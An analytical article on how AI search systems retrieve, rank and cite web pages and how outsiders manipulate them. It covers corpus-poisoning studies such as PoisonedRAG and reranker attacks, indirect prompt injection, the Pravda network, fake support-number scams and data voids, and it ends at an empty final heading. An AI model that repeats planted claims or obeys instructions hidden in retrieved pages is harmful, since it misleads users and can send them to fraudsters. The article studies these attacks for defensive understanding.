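# How retrieved web sources shape chatbot answers, and how they can be manipulated

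## How a chatbot turns web pages into an answer

AI search is a chatbot or search feature that retrieves live web pages and uses them to write an answer, usually with links to some of those pages. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity all offer it, and Google places a version called AI Overviews above its ordinary list of results. Older search engines returned only the list for users to read through, whereas AI search selects and summarizes pages before the user sees any of them. The people who write those pages, who can be almost anyone, therefore have some influence over the answer.

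Chatbots that answer from web pages use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model draws on documents fetched for the question as well as on what it learned in training. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020 as "models which combine pre-trained parametric and non-parametric memory for language generation" (quoted in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, 2026). Parametric memory is what training stored in the model's numerical weights. Non-parametric memory is the outside collection of documents, which is fixed in many RAG systems. Chatbots that search the open web came later. *Significant updates to ChatGPT Search are coming* (2025), a blog post by the vendor Scrunch, dates ChatGPT's web search to October 2023 and describes an early version that sent a keyword query to Bing. Google introduced AI Mode, its conversational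 search, in March 2025, according to Seobility's *Google AI Mode*. By December 2025, Google was showing an AI Overview for 51.5% of the 5,000 real-user queries that Grossman, Smith and colleagues tested in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026).

### From a question to a set of searches

Suppose a homeowner asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, an example from Google's guide for website owners. The system must first decide whether to search, and in most current products the model makes that decision. OpenAI's developer documentation says the model bases it on the content of the prompt. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent page for Claude, lists what triggers a search: recent events, current prices, details about companies or people that might have changed, and explicit requests to look something up. Claude answers questions about established facts and basic science without searching.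 By these criteria, the lawn question may or may not trigger a search, because weeding advice is long established but the products on sale change.

A new web page can influence a chatbot's answer only if the model searches the web before writing it. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental-health questions, sent 380 requests to each of three models through their APIs, the interfaces that software developers use. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3% of them, and Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data for 88.2%. Perplexity's Sonar, which cannot decline to search, did so every time. When gpt-5.4-mini didn't search, its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters, so a long answer doesn't show that the model looked anything up. The consumer products left out citations in 7.3% of responses, compared with 19.8% for the APIs.

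A query's phrasing also affects whether Google shows an AI Overview. Grossman and colleagues got one for 94.6% of a set of explanatory questions taken from Reddit, but for only 17.4% of short shopping queries. Rewriting one set of full questions as keywords lowered the rate from 86.2% to 76.5%.

Once a search begins, the model rewrites the user's question. Google calls this query fan-out, in which several related searches run at the same time. For a question about a weedy lawn, Google gives the examples of searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a further round, in which ChatGPT looks at the first results and sends narrower queries. ChatGPT can also use the person's approximate location and saved memories when rewriting the question, so two people who ask the same thing may trigger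 different searches.

The search queries a chatbot writes can differ considerably from the user's question. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) ran 651 questions about US home internet through the APIs of two small models, gpt-5.4-nano and gemini-3.1-flash-lite, 13 times over 11 days. The API for gpt-5.4-nano returns the model's search queries and the pages found. That model split each question into about four keyword-style queries, kept 43% of the user's words, and added a brand the user had not named to 28% of the queries. Of all the distinct queries in two same-day runs of the same question, only 2.7% appeared in both runs. For cited pages, the overlap was 15%. Someone writing a web page therefore cannot know in advance which words it will have to match.

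### Finding and ranking the pages

The rewritten queries go to a search index, a stored copy of crawled pages arranged for fast lookup. A page outside the index can't be selected. For its AI features, Google requires that a page be in the index and eligible to appear in ordinary Search with a snippet, the short excerpt under a result, and that the site be included in those features. OpenAI asks site owners to allow its crawler, and ChatGPT also sends queries to outside search providers. Microsoft's Copilot turns the prompt into a short Bing query, while Amazon has built its own index, according to AWS's *Web Search*. A page can meet all these technical conditions and still contain false information.

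Search systems score pages against a query in two main ways. One is keyword scoring, which gives a page a higher score for containing the query's words. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, adds less for each repetition of a word, and corrects for length so that long pages don't score higher just for being long. Keyword scoring can miss relevant pages that use different words from the query. For example, a page about killing dandelions in turf may share no words with a query about removing weeds from lawns.

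Embeddings deal with that weakness. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The engine then compares the query's vector **q** with the page's vector **d** by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**d**‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A score near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts are mostly unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the query is (0.6, 0.8) and the dandelion page is (0.8, 0.6), both vectors have length 1 and the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A page about financing a lawnmower, at (0.96, −0.28), scores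 about 0.35.

Many systems use both methods. In a walkthrough of a product-search system, the engineer slavadubrov (2026) runs them in parallel, merges the two ranked lists, and then reranks the results. Reranking is a second scoring step that decides which retrieved pages go to the chatbot. It commonly uses a model that takes the query and the page together as a single input. This is more accurate than comparing two vectors computed separately, but far too slow to run over a whole index, so the model scores only the pages already retrieved.

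Commercial engines keep most of their ranking factors at this stage secret. OpenAI refers only to "multiple factors". Chen and Koudas compared ChatGPT's ranking with both kinds of text match and found a correlation of 0.20 with embedding similarity and 0.08 with BM25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Meaning therefore counts for more than wording, but both correlations are low, so other factors determine most of the ranking. Google says in its guide that its AI features are rooted in the core Search ranking. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and Koudas's finding that only 5.6% of the pages Gemini cited were in Google's top ten for the queries Gemini had written. However, they tested a small Gemini model through the API, which may behave differently from AI Overviews.

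### Writing the answer and attaching links

The remaining material goes into the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. This material may be a whole page or only a snippet. AWS has separate search and fetch operations, and the search returns titles, addresses and snippets. With OpenAI's tool, a reasoning model can open a page and look for a passage inside it. Recent Claude models write and run code to filter the results, and only what passes the filter enters the context.

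The amount of surrounding text affects how much influence one sentence can have. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) used snippets of about 25 words and full Reddit threads of roughly 2,000 to 19,000 characters. A 13-word addition is about half as long as one of those snippets, while the text the researchers added to the full threads never exceeded 4% of the total.

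The model then writes the answer, drawing on both the pages in its context and its training. The order of the pages can affect which ones it cites. In a controlled experiment, Chen and Koudas took eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated them through the eight positions. The model behind ChatGPT cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. Training also affects the answer. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, no cited page named that brand either.

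According to Google's documentation, a Gemini response includes a list of web sources and a second record that links each stretch of the answer, by its start and end position, to one or more of them. Anthropic's citations include up to 150 characters of the cited passage. These links show that the system has associated a sentence with a page, but readers still have to check whether the page supports the sentence. OpenAI warns its users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

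A deep-research agent repeats the whole cycle many times before it writes a long report. It breaks the task into parts, searches, stores interim findings, and uses them to plan the next searches. Such agents differ from ordinary chatbots only by degree. Anthropic estimates that a single fact takes one to three searches and a comparison can take ten or more. OpenAI advises developers to run its longest searches in the background because they last several minutes. In tests on 176 questions, Zhang and colleagues found that STORM, an open-source agent that researches each topic from three perspectives over three turns, retrieved an average of 28.4 distinct pages per question. OmniThink, a simpler agent, retrieved 5.9. Each extra round gives a page another chance to reach the model, and a claim picked up early can influence later queries.

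### Retrieved, cited and used

A page is *retrieved* when it reaches the model, *cited* when the answer links to it, and *used* when its content appears in the answer. Much confusion about AI search comes from treating these separate events as one.

In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those it ranked 11 to 20. All 22,315 addresses it cited were among the pages its search had returned.

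An answer can also cite a page for one harmless detail and leave out its main claim, or repeat a page's claim and credit a different page. Zhang and colleagues often saw the first case. They intercepted search results on their way to the agent and added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to the text of one page, leaving the live page unchanged. Whenever the altered page reached Co-STORM, a system related to STORM, the report cited it, but only about half of those reports included the invented name.

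Developers can ask OpenAI for the complete list of pages consulted, but an ordinary user sees little beyond the citations. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, examined four public AI search products and concluded that the engine generates the displayed list of sources along with the answer, so the list does not show which pages the engine took in but left uncredited. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that a page played no part in the answer. The finding also limits what measurements of AI visibility can show, including those that the researchers' own company sells.

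### The chance that a claim gets through

The distinction leads to a simple formula, which Zhang and colleagues use to analyse their experiments. Let E be the event that the page reaches the model and M the event that its claim appears in the answer. Then

P(M) = P(E) × P(M | E)

The probability that a page's claim appears in an answer is the probability that the page reaches the model times the probability that the model repeats the claim once it has the page. Suppose a web page praises a made-up weedkiller. Out of 100 people who ask about weedy lawns, 40 get an answer for which the engine retrieved that page, and 15 of those 40 answers mention the weedkiller. The first probability is 0.40 and the second is 0.375, so the probability that an answer mentions the weedkiller is 0.15. If the page ranked higher and reached the model 80 times instead of 40, with the second probability unchanged,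 30 people would read about the weedkiller.

In the Co-STORM simulation, the altered page reached the agent in 60.6% of runs and the invented name appeared in 30.7% of reports. So when the page reached the agent, the name appeared in the report about 51% of the time. The 60.6% figure is high partly because the researchers altered whichever user-written page the searches on each topic returned most often.

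The formula holds only if the claim never appears in an answer when the page has not reached the model. An invented name meets this condition, and Zhang and colleagues saw no mention of one in any run where the page had not reached the agent. The 46% figure for ChatGPT suggests that a well-known brand does not meet it. If the model might already know the claim or find it elsewhere, the formula needs a second term, P(not E) × P(M | not E). If several pages carry the same claim, E becomes the event that at least one of them reaches the model, and P(M | E) may depend on how many do.

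Mehri and colleagues set a similar condition for the citation version of the formula, in which the chance that a source is cited equals the chance that it is retrieved times the chance that it is cited once retrieved. The engine must retrieve every source it cites. ChatGPT met this condition in the replay. Anyone who treats the displayed source list as the full set of retrieved pages may break the condition without noticing, and the product is then too low.

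Whether a chatbot cites a given source is best described as a probability, because the same question can produce different results from one minute to the next. In July 2026, Mehri and colleagues put 100 queries to ChatGPT three times on each of 12 occasions. Two answers from the same occasion shared only about 30% of their cited websites, barely more than the 28% shared by answers from different days. Asking a question once is therefore a poor way to measure how often a source is cited. Even if a source is missing from three answers in a row, its true citation rate could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

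Much of the debate about manipulation concerns which of the two factors a publisher can influence, and whether more pages, better-placed pages or a lack of rival pages has the most effect on it.

### Three kinds of access

Outsiders can interfere with the pipeline in several ways, and the ways differ most in the access they require.

The most demanding method for an attacker is to write directly to the document store a system retrieves from, such as a company's internal knowledge base. Laboratory studies of corpus poisoning, which means placing false or slanted documents where a retrieval system will find them, usually use this method. Experiments on fixed stores generally assume the attacker has write access, but Zhang and colleagues object that this is often unrealistic for private or curated collections.

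An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the store, by hiding instructions to the model in a page and waiting for a system to retrieve it. This can work because a language model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same stream, and may treat a command in the page as if it came from someone entitled to give one. An injected instruction tries to change what the model does, whereas a planted false claim changes only the information it receives. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* that the instruction also has to survive retrieval and filtering intact.

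Ordinary publishing requires the least access. A person registers an account on a public platform and posts, or edits an existing page, and the text reads like any other evidence. Liu and colleagues used only this method in their experiments on ten AI search platforms, and had no access to any index, model or ranking system. A filter that looks for hidden commands won't catch such a post, because it contains none. What follows is mainly about ordinary publishing.

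Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is the trade of writing and placing web content so that AI search cites or repeats it. The term comes from a 2024 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues, who treated a source's visibility in a generated answer as something to optimize and found that features such as quotations and statistics could affect it. Much GEO is legitimate marketing of real products, such as when a shop rewrites its lawn-care page to answer common questions. Google's spam policy prohibits producing separate pages for every variation of a search mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers, but such pages go through the same retrieval steps as honest ones.

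## The view that sheer volume carries a claim into answers

The simplest explanation of how a false claim gets into AI answers is that somebody published it many times. On this view, the number of pages carrying a claim matters more than where they appear or how good they are. People who run influence campaigns seem to believe this. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, a column from October 2026, describes the website of a supposed US think tank that published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. Seventy-three of the reports appeared within two days, and none had a byline. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The aim was to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. These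 figures show how much work went into the campaign, but they are a poor guide to how many chatbot answers changed.

### Why more pages should help

The case for volume starts with the model's search queries, which are hard to predict. In Chen and Koudas's tests, the same query rarely recurred, even on the same day. Fifty pages that approach a subject from different directions will suit more of the possible wordings than a single page would.

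Volume can also crowd out pages that contradict the claim, because a model reads a limited number of pages per question. In the formula P(M) = P(E) × P(M | E), extra pages raise P(E), the chance that the claim reaches the model. By displacing contradicting pages, they may also raise P(M | E), the chance that the model then repeats the claim. A large campaign is also hard to undo, because deleting one post leaves the others up.

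A short calculation gives a sense of the possible gain. Suppose that any one page has a probability p of reaching the model for a given question, and that the pages succeed or fail independently of each other. One page misses with probability 1 − p, and all n pages miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.05, a single page has a 5% chance, five pages together have a 23% chance, and twenty have 64%. Each additional page adds less, so forty pages reach 87% and it takes 59 to pass 95%. By this arithmetic, a publisher whose individual pages are nearly always ignored can still get the claim to the model most of the time by publishing enough of them.

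Copies break the assumption of independence. Twenty identical pages have the same words and the same embedding, so a query that misses one will usually miss them all, and together they have little more than the 5% chance of a single page. They may do somewhat better on different websites, since some sites rank higher than others. Four texts posted five times each behave more like four pages than twenty, with a chance of about 19%.

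Dependence between pages can also help the publisher. If each of twenty pages matched a different twentieth of the possible wordings, one of them would always match and the chance would be 100%. The true chance for n pages can lie anywhere between p and n × p, capped at 1, and the number of pages alone does not determine it. The formula also treats p as fixed, although pages from the same campaign compete with each other for places. So the strongest version of the volume view is that many pages help when they differ enough to match different searches.

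### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the standard laboratory demonstration. The work dates from 2024, and its models, such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are now several generations old. The researchers planted false texts in a fixed collection of documents, which is corpus poisoning rather than ordinary publishing. They did not change how the language model or the retriever was trained.

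A planted text has to meet two conditions. The *retrieval condition* is that it must be among the k texts the system scores as most similar to the question, because the model is given only those texts. The *generation condition* is that the model must give the attacker's chosen answer when the planted text is the only one provided. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that produces this answer alone would probably also do so alongside others. The two conditions correspond roughly to the two factors in the formula for P(M).

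They used three collections. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 texts and HotpotQA has 5,233,329, both from Wikipedia, while MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 texts from the wider web. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection's question set and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. For each question, they planted five texts supporting the wrong answer. The system retrieved five texts per question, so the planted ones could take all five places. In the harder version of the test, the attacker couldn't see the collection or query either the retriever or the model.

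Before the attack, the system using PaLM 2 correctly answered 70% of the questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS-MARCO. After the attack, it gave the attacker's wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of them, respectively. Across the eight language models tested, this rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

Comparisons with weaker attacks show that both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, texts that matched the question perfectly but contained no false claim took all five places, yet produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Texts that made the false claim but weren't tailored to the question took about half the places and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time.

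The size of the collection made almost no difference. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, again with five planted texts per question, success rates were between 94% and 100%. This is evidence against the idea that a claim must outnumber the rest of the web to get into answers, because even in a collection that large, five texts can be all that a model is given about one question.

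The number of planted texts did matter within that small space. The attack's success rate rose with each planted text up to five, enough to fill the available places, and then levelled off. When the researchers fixed the mix of planted and genuine texts directly, the attack became highly reliable once more than three of the five were planted. Having the system read more texts lowered the success rate, because the additional texts were genuine. With 50 texts per question, about a tenth of them planted, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%, which is still high for such a small share.

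These results fit the idea that a claim prevails by appearing more often than its rivals. However, the system has room for only five texts, so each planted text that gets in also displaces a genuine one. The claim may carry into the answer because it is repeated, or because little opposing evidence remains. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies how often the claim appears while keeping the opposing evidence in place.

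An attacker may need many planted pages to influence answers to a wide range of questions, even if a handful is enough for a narrow campaign. When the researchers checked 1,000 questions they had not targeted, planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. Each question therefore needed its own texts. At five texts per question, influencing the answers to 10,000 separate questions would take 50,000 texts, minus any that closely related questions could share.

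Systems also gave the planted answer less often when they did more than retrieve once and answer. An agent that alternated between reasoning and searching gave it for 72% of Natural Questions items, 58% of HotpotQA items and 52% of MS-MARCO items. Two forms of RAG designed to check whether retrieved texts were relevant lowered the rate only to between 73% and 87%, because the planted texts were relevant, though false.

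### When one document is enough

The basic PoisonedRAG setup had no reranker, although many real systems use one. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added one trained only on ordinary documents, not on attacks. Their system retrieved 100 passages per question, and the reranker chose five. On Natural Questions, with the small open model Llama3-8B writing the answers, the success rate of PoisonedRAG's five texts fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. Another older attack's success rate fell from 85.8% to 3.0%.

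Rerankers process the question and the passage together, so they can detect when a passage fits a question only superficially. The researchers also added the question to every candidate before scoring, so that a planted text gained no advantage by repeating it. The drop might be smaller in a system without that step. Still, five planted texts that would make up most of a simple retriever's results may never reach the model when the retriever is better.

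Yang and colleagues then built a stronger attack by improving the quality of the planted text instead of increasing its quantity. A single document produced the wrong answer for 58.6% of the Natural Questions items and 31.6% of the MS-MARCO items, compared with 34.8% and 24.4% for PoisonedRAG, which used five documents against the same reranker. The single-document attack required access to the reranker's internal parameters, which an outsider would not have for a commercial search engine. A version without that access reached 63.0% on Natural Questions with five documents.

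More documents still helped the stronger attack, and the size of the gain can be used to check the formula. The last column shows the expected success rate with five documents if each had an independent chance of producing the wrong answer, equal to the rate for one document.

| Collection | One document | Five documents | Five, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58.6% | 72.2% | 98.8% |
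| MS-MARCO | 31.6% | 53.0% | 85.0% |

The real gains were much smaller than independence predicts. One likely reason is that questions differ in difficulty. If a question has strong genuine pages, or the model can already answer it correctly without retrieval, all five planted documents tend to fail together. This can happen even when no two of them share a sentence, so literal copying is not the only reason the formula overestimates the gains.

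In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) limited every attack they tested to one document per question. Their own attack, which presents the false answer as an update to the accepted one, succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions items, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA items and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO items, depending on the model. These figures overstate how well a single document works, because the researchers searched small samples of the collections, with at most 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions and 200 for HotpotQA, instead of millions. A relevant planted document can easily reach the top few results in so small a pool, so the experiment is better evidence about the second factor, whether a model repeats a claim it has read, than about the first.

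Single-document attacks weaken the volume view because they can succeed without repetition. One well-made document can beat five weaker ones. A single page can also be enough outside a fixed collection, as Zhang and colleagues found when they altered one page in an agent's search results. The table fits a more modest version of the view, in which extra pages make up for the weakness of each one. The five documents added 21 percentage points on MS-MARCO, where one document did badly, and 14 on Natural Questions, where one did well.

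These are all controlled experiments, whereas a live search engine chooses from pages the attacker doesn't control, using ranking signals the attacker can't see. Live tests that vary the number of articles, discussed later, address that difference directly.

### The Pravda network

Outside the laboratory, the best-known case for the volume view is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news stories. Viginum, the French government agency that looks for foreign disinformation, first detected the network and described it publicly in February 2024 as Portal Kombat. Records link its early sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea founded by Yevgeny Shevchenko. By April 2024, Viginum had counted at least 224 sites.

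The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, estimated in early 2025 that the sites published at least 3.6 million articles a year, and thought the true figure was probably higher. The Times of London found over 350,000 articles in February 2025 alone, or about 12,500 a day. The articles appeared in more than fifty languages, including Welsh, Maori and Scottish Gaelic. Linguists said the Gaelic had picked up traces of the Bible from the translation software. Few people seem to read the articles, since the sites averaged 31,000 visits a month in November 2023. The American Sunlight Project concluded that much of the material was meant for language models to absorb in training, and named the practice "LLM grooming".

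In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 responses, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. Fifty-six responses, or about 12%, linked to articles from the network.

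The headline 33% figure is weak evidence for the effect of volume. NewsGuard chose claims that the network had promoted, many of which were also circulating on social media and other Russian outlets. It did not compare them with similar claims that the network had published less often or not at all. Two of the three kinds of prompt also pushed the chatbot towards the false answer, so the overall rate will be higher than an ordinary user would encounter. The links are firmer evidence, since they show that some chatbots were finding the network's pages and treating them as sources. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, also observed popular chatbots citing the network in 2025.

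Even the links don't show why the claims reached the answers. Millions of articles may have overwhelmed better sources, or hardly anyone else may have written about those particular claims, in which case a few articles could have had the same effect.

NewsGuard also runs a broader audit of false news claims from many origins. In August 2025, the ten chatbots it tested repeated such claims in 35% of responses, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard linked the change to the spread of live web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages. The chatbots in both audits are now old, so their rates are not reliable estimates for current products.

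### Training data and live search

The theory of LLM grooming is about training, but the links NewsGuard found are evidence of live search. Volume may matter more for one route than for the other.

In live search, a page can affect an answer as soon as the engine indexes it, and its influence ends when the engine drops it. The answer may include a link, so a reader may notice where the claim came from. In training, a page has no effect until a developer collects it, keeps it through filtering, and trains a new model. The effect can then outlast the page, and the model has no record of which document a given statement came from. Columbia Journalism Review's columnist worries about this, writing that citations and sources vanish once a claim is in the training data. However, the column moves too quickly from retrieval to training. A company may store the pages its chatbot retrieves and train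 on them later, but reading a page to answer one question does not change the model's weights.

Repeating a claim across many articles makes more sense for influencing training than for influencing search. A search engine returns a limited number of results per question, and the thousandth article about a claim will rarely be among them. A training set has room for far more, so each additional article that survives filtering could reinforce the claim in what the model learns. Developers usually remove duplicates, which would reduce the number of articles included from a network that mostly republishes and translates the same stories. Translation might partly get around this, because a filter that compares exact wording won't match a Welsh article with its Russian original.

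NewsGuard's audit doesn't show how much of the effect came through each route. About a third of the 450 responses, or 150, were false, but only 56 responses linked to the network, so most of the false answers had no such link. Those answers could have come from training, from other websites that made the same claim, or from network pages that the chatbot read but didn't cite. Researchers could investigate this by asking the same questions with web search switched off, or by planting a claim that nobody had made before the model's training ended, which is why an invented product name is useful in experiments on live search.

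### Fake support numbers

Fraud is a more recent example of using volume to influence search. Scammers have long planted false customer-service numbers in ordinary search results. Gizmodo reported that the security company Aurascape found such numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. People who call these numbers expecting a company's support line reach the scammers.

In September 2026, Israeli security researchers described a much larger campaign, which they named Dark Sourcery. Their detection system found attacks of this kind against 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language report that draws on the trade publication Israel Defense. The scammers posted large numbers of messages, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages, written to do well in search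 engines and AI answers. In some cases, ChatGPT, Gemini or AI Overviews then gave the false phone number or link as the company's own. A traveller trying to change a flight might reach a call centre that offers to help, then asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would.

The researchers stress that nobody had to hack a model, and the planted pages contain a false fact rather than a hidden command. The campaign also fits the strongest version of the volume view. People ask for help with cancellations, refunds, lost bags and locked accounts at hundreds of companies, and they phrase their questions in many ways. A real company may have one contact page that covers all of these, whereas a scammer can make a page for each. The many pages would serve to cover many searches, much as PoisonedRAG's planted texts worked only for the questions they were written for.

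Dark Sourcery reports that scammers targeted 374 brands, but not for how many of them the fake numbers reached users. It also doesn't compare heavily and lightly targeted companies. It therefore shows that mass posting sometimes works, but not how much the number of posts matters. The posts varied in format and location, and a few well-placed ones may have accounted for most of the successes.

The companies' responses show how easily their processes for handling reports can exclude such a problem. NEWSru.co.il reports that Google considered this kind of misinformation outside the scope of its vulnerability disclosure program. OpenAI closed the researchers' report because a language model's answers vary too much for the results to be reproduced consistently. But variation is normal in AI search, and an occasional fault can still do harm when many people use the system. If a fake number came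 up in 5% of answers, a reviewer who asked three times would have an 86% chance of never seeing it, while about 50 of every 1,000 customers who asked would get the scammer's number.

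## The view that gaps in the web matter more than volume

A planted page is more likely to influence an answer when it has little competition. On this view, a false claim gets into an answer mainly because the web has nothing better on the exact question asked, so one page may be as effective as a thousand. This gap is called a data void, a search term for which little or no reliable content exists.

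### How a data void works

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" after watching conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers target search terms that few other people used. He and danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher, set out the idea in *Data Voids* (2018), which gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of weather, property and directory sites that generate a page for every town in the country. Hardly anyone searched for the place, and a new site could easily have reached the first page of results.

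Competition from honest pages could matter more than the volume of planted ones. Suppose a model reads the five top-ranked pages for a query. If five honest pages outrank a planted page, the model never sees it, and it wouldn't see any of a hundred planted pages of the same quality either. If there are only four honest pages, the planted page takes fifth place. If there are none, the model reads only the planted page. A void therefore raises both factors in the formula for P(M), because the planted page is more likely to reach the model and the model is less likely to see anything that contradicts it.

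Search engines were poorly prepared for such gaps. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that they never told users there was too little information, because their designers wanted them to return something. A chatbot may make matters worse, because its fluent answer removes the warning readers get from seeing a results page full of obscure blogs and forum posts.

### Five types of void

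The 2018 report described three types of void. A longer version in 2019 described five, which Golebiewski and boyd distinguish by how each gap arises.

*Breaking news* creates a void when many people suddenly search for a name that few pages mention. In November 2017, a gunman opened fire in a Baptist church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. Before news organizations had published much, people coordinating on online forums used Twitter and Reddit to link him with antifa, the left-wing anti-fascist movement. Newsweek then reported the rumor under a headline that attributed it to far-right media. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes how search results cut off the attribution, so the headline appeared to state the rumor as fact.

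Manipulators create some data voids themselves by coining *strategic new terms*. According to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, the label "crisis actors" began on internet forums, where conspiracy theorists applied it to survivors and parents from the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. The phrase reached national news six years later, after the Parkland school shooting, when CNN interviewed a student who denied being a crisis actor. People who searched for the phrase found years of conspiracy material because mainstream outlets had rarely used it.

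*Outdated terms* leave a gap because writers stop using them before searchers do. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "social justice", a phrase that hostile writers took over from activists and institutions and turned into an insult. *Fragmented concepts* are different names for one subject that lead to different sets of pages. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate clusters of material with different politics. *Problematic queries* are loaded questions that serious sources seldom address in those words. At one time, asking whether the Holocaust happened brought up pages by deniers.

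A data void depends on the wording of a search, so even a subject with a large literature can have one. Reporters soon fill a void that breaking news creates, but search companies find it much harder to deal with a term that somebody has invented to create one.

### An audit of Kremlin-linked sources

The Pravda network is the best-known case for the volume view, but there is also evidence from it against that view. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on April 22, 2025. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit of the network. Three were about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five contained details that the researchers had found only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times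 from Manchester and four times from Bern, then read all 416 responses to look for false claims and links to the network.

Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. That 5% is far below NewsGuard's 33%, perhaps partly because the researchers asked only plain yes-or-no questions. The chatbot used a Pravda link to back up a false claim in just four responses. Of the other 30 that linked to a Pravda site, ten presented the network as one side in conflicting reports, and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

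Alyukov and colleagues argue that if flooding had worked, the network should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, all 34 links to it came from narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none appeared in the 96 responses to broad questions. Because the network copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media cover the subject, the researchers attribute the uneven results to gaps in what the rest of the web covers.

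The argument is good, but the evidence for it is weaker than the total of 416 responses makes it seem. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 links and Grok-2 the other six. The links came from only five of the 13 questions, and a chatbot usually treated a repeated question the same way, so they are not 34 independent pieces of evidence. All five questions were narrow, but so were ten of the 13. Five questions drawn at random would all be narrow about 20% of the time, so the pattern could be luck.

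Because the narrow questions also borrowed their details from Pravda stories, the network's pages would have matched them closely even if reliable pages existed, and the audit does not report how many reliable pages were available for each question. Links to the network also don't explain most of the false answers, since Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to a Pravda site. Gemini may have made up some of those answers, although Alyukov and colleagues think this is unlikely because they found no made-up web addresses and several chatbots got the same questions wrong.

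### The reply from the volume side

Supporters of the volume view can accept the audit's findings and reply that publishers find the gaps by flooding the web. Nobody knows in advance which obscure questions people will ask, or which of them reputable sites will ignore, but a network that publishes 3.6 million articles a year doesn't need to. If one article in a thousand happened to address a question with no good answer online, the network would fill 3,600 gaps a year.

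Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, similarly argues that a false story first saturates fringe outlets, and chatbots then pick up the terms those outlets have repeated. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting gaps in the web, known as data voids, to influence chatbots. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, considers the audit consistent with NewsGuard's results because propaganda does best on obscure topics in both.

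Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target gaps in web coverage, but they would expect it to concentrate on niche subjects, which the Pravda network does not do. Their argument counters the claim that the network targets gaps deliberately, but not the idea that a network can fill them by publishing about everything.

Still, this reply leaves out a large part of the original volume view, that a mass of false pages overwhelms good ones, and keeps only the claim that such a mass will include some pages without rivals. The two positions predict different results for a single question. If gaps matter more, the first false page in a gap should make a great difference and the hundredth almost none. On a well-covered question, even the hundredth may have no effect.

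### The Abu Dhabi experiment

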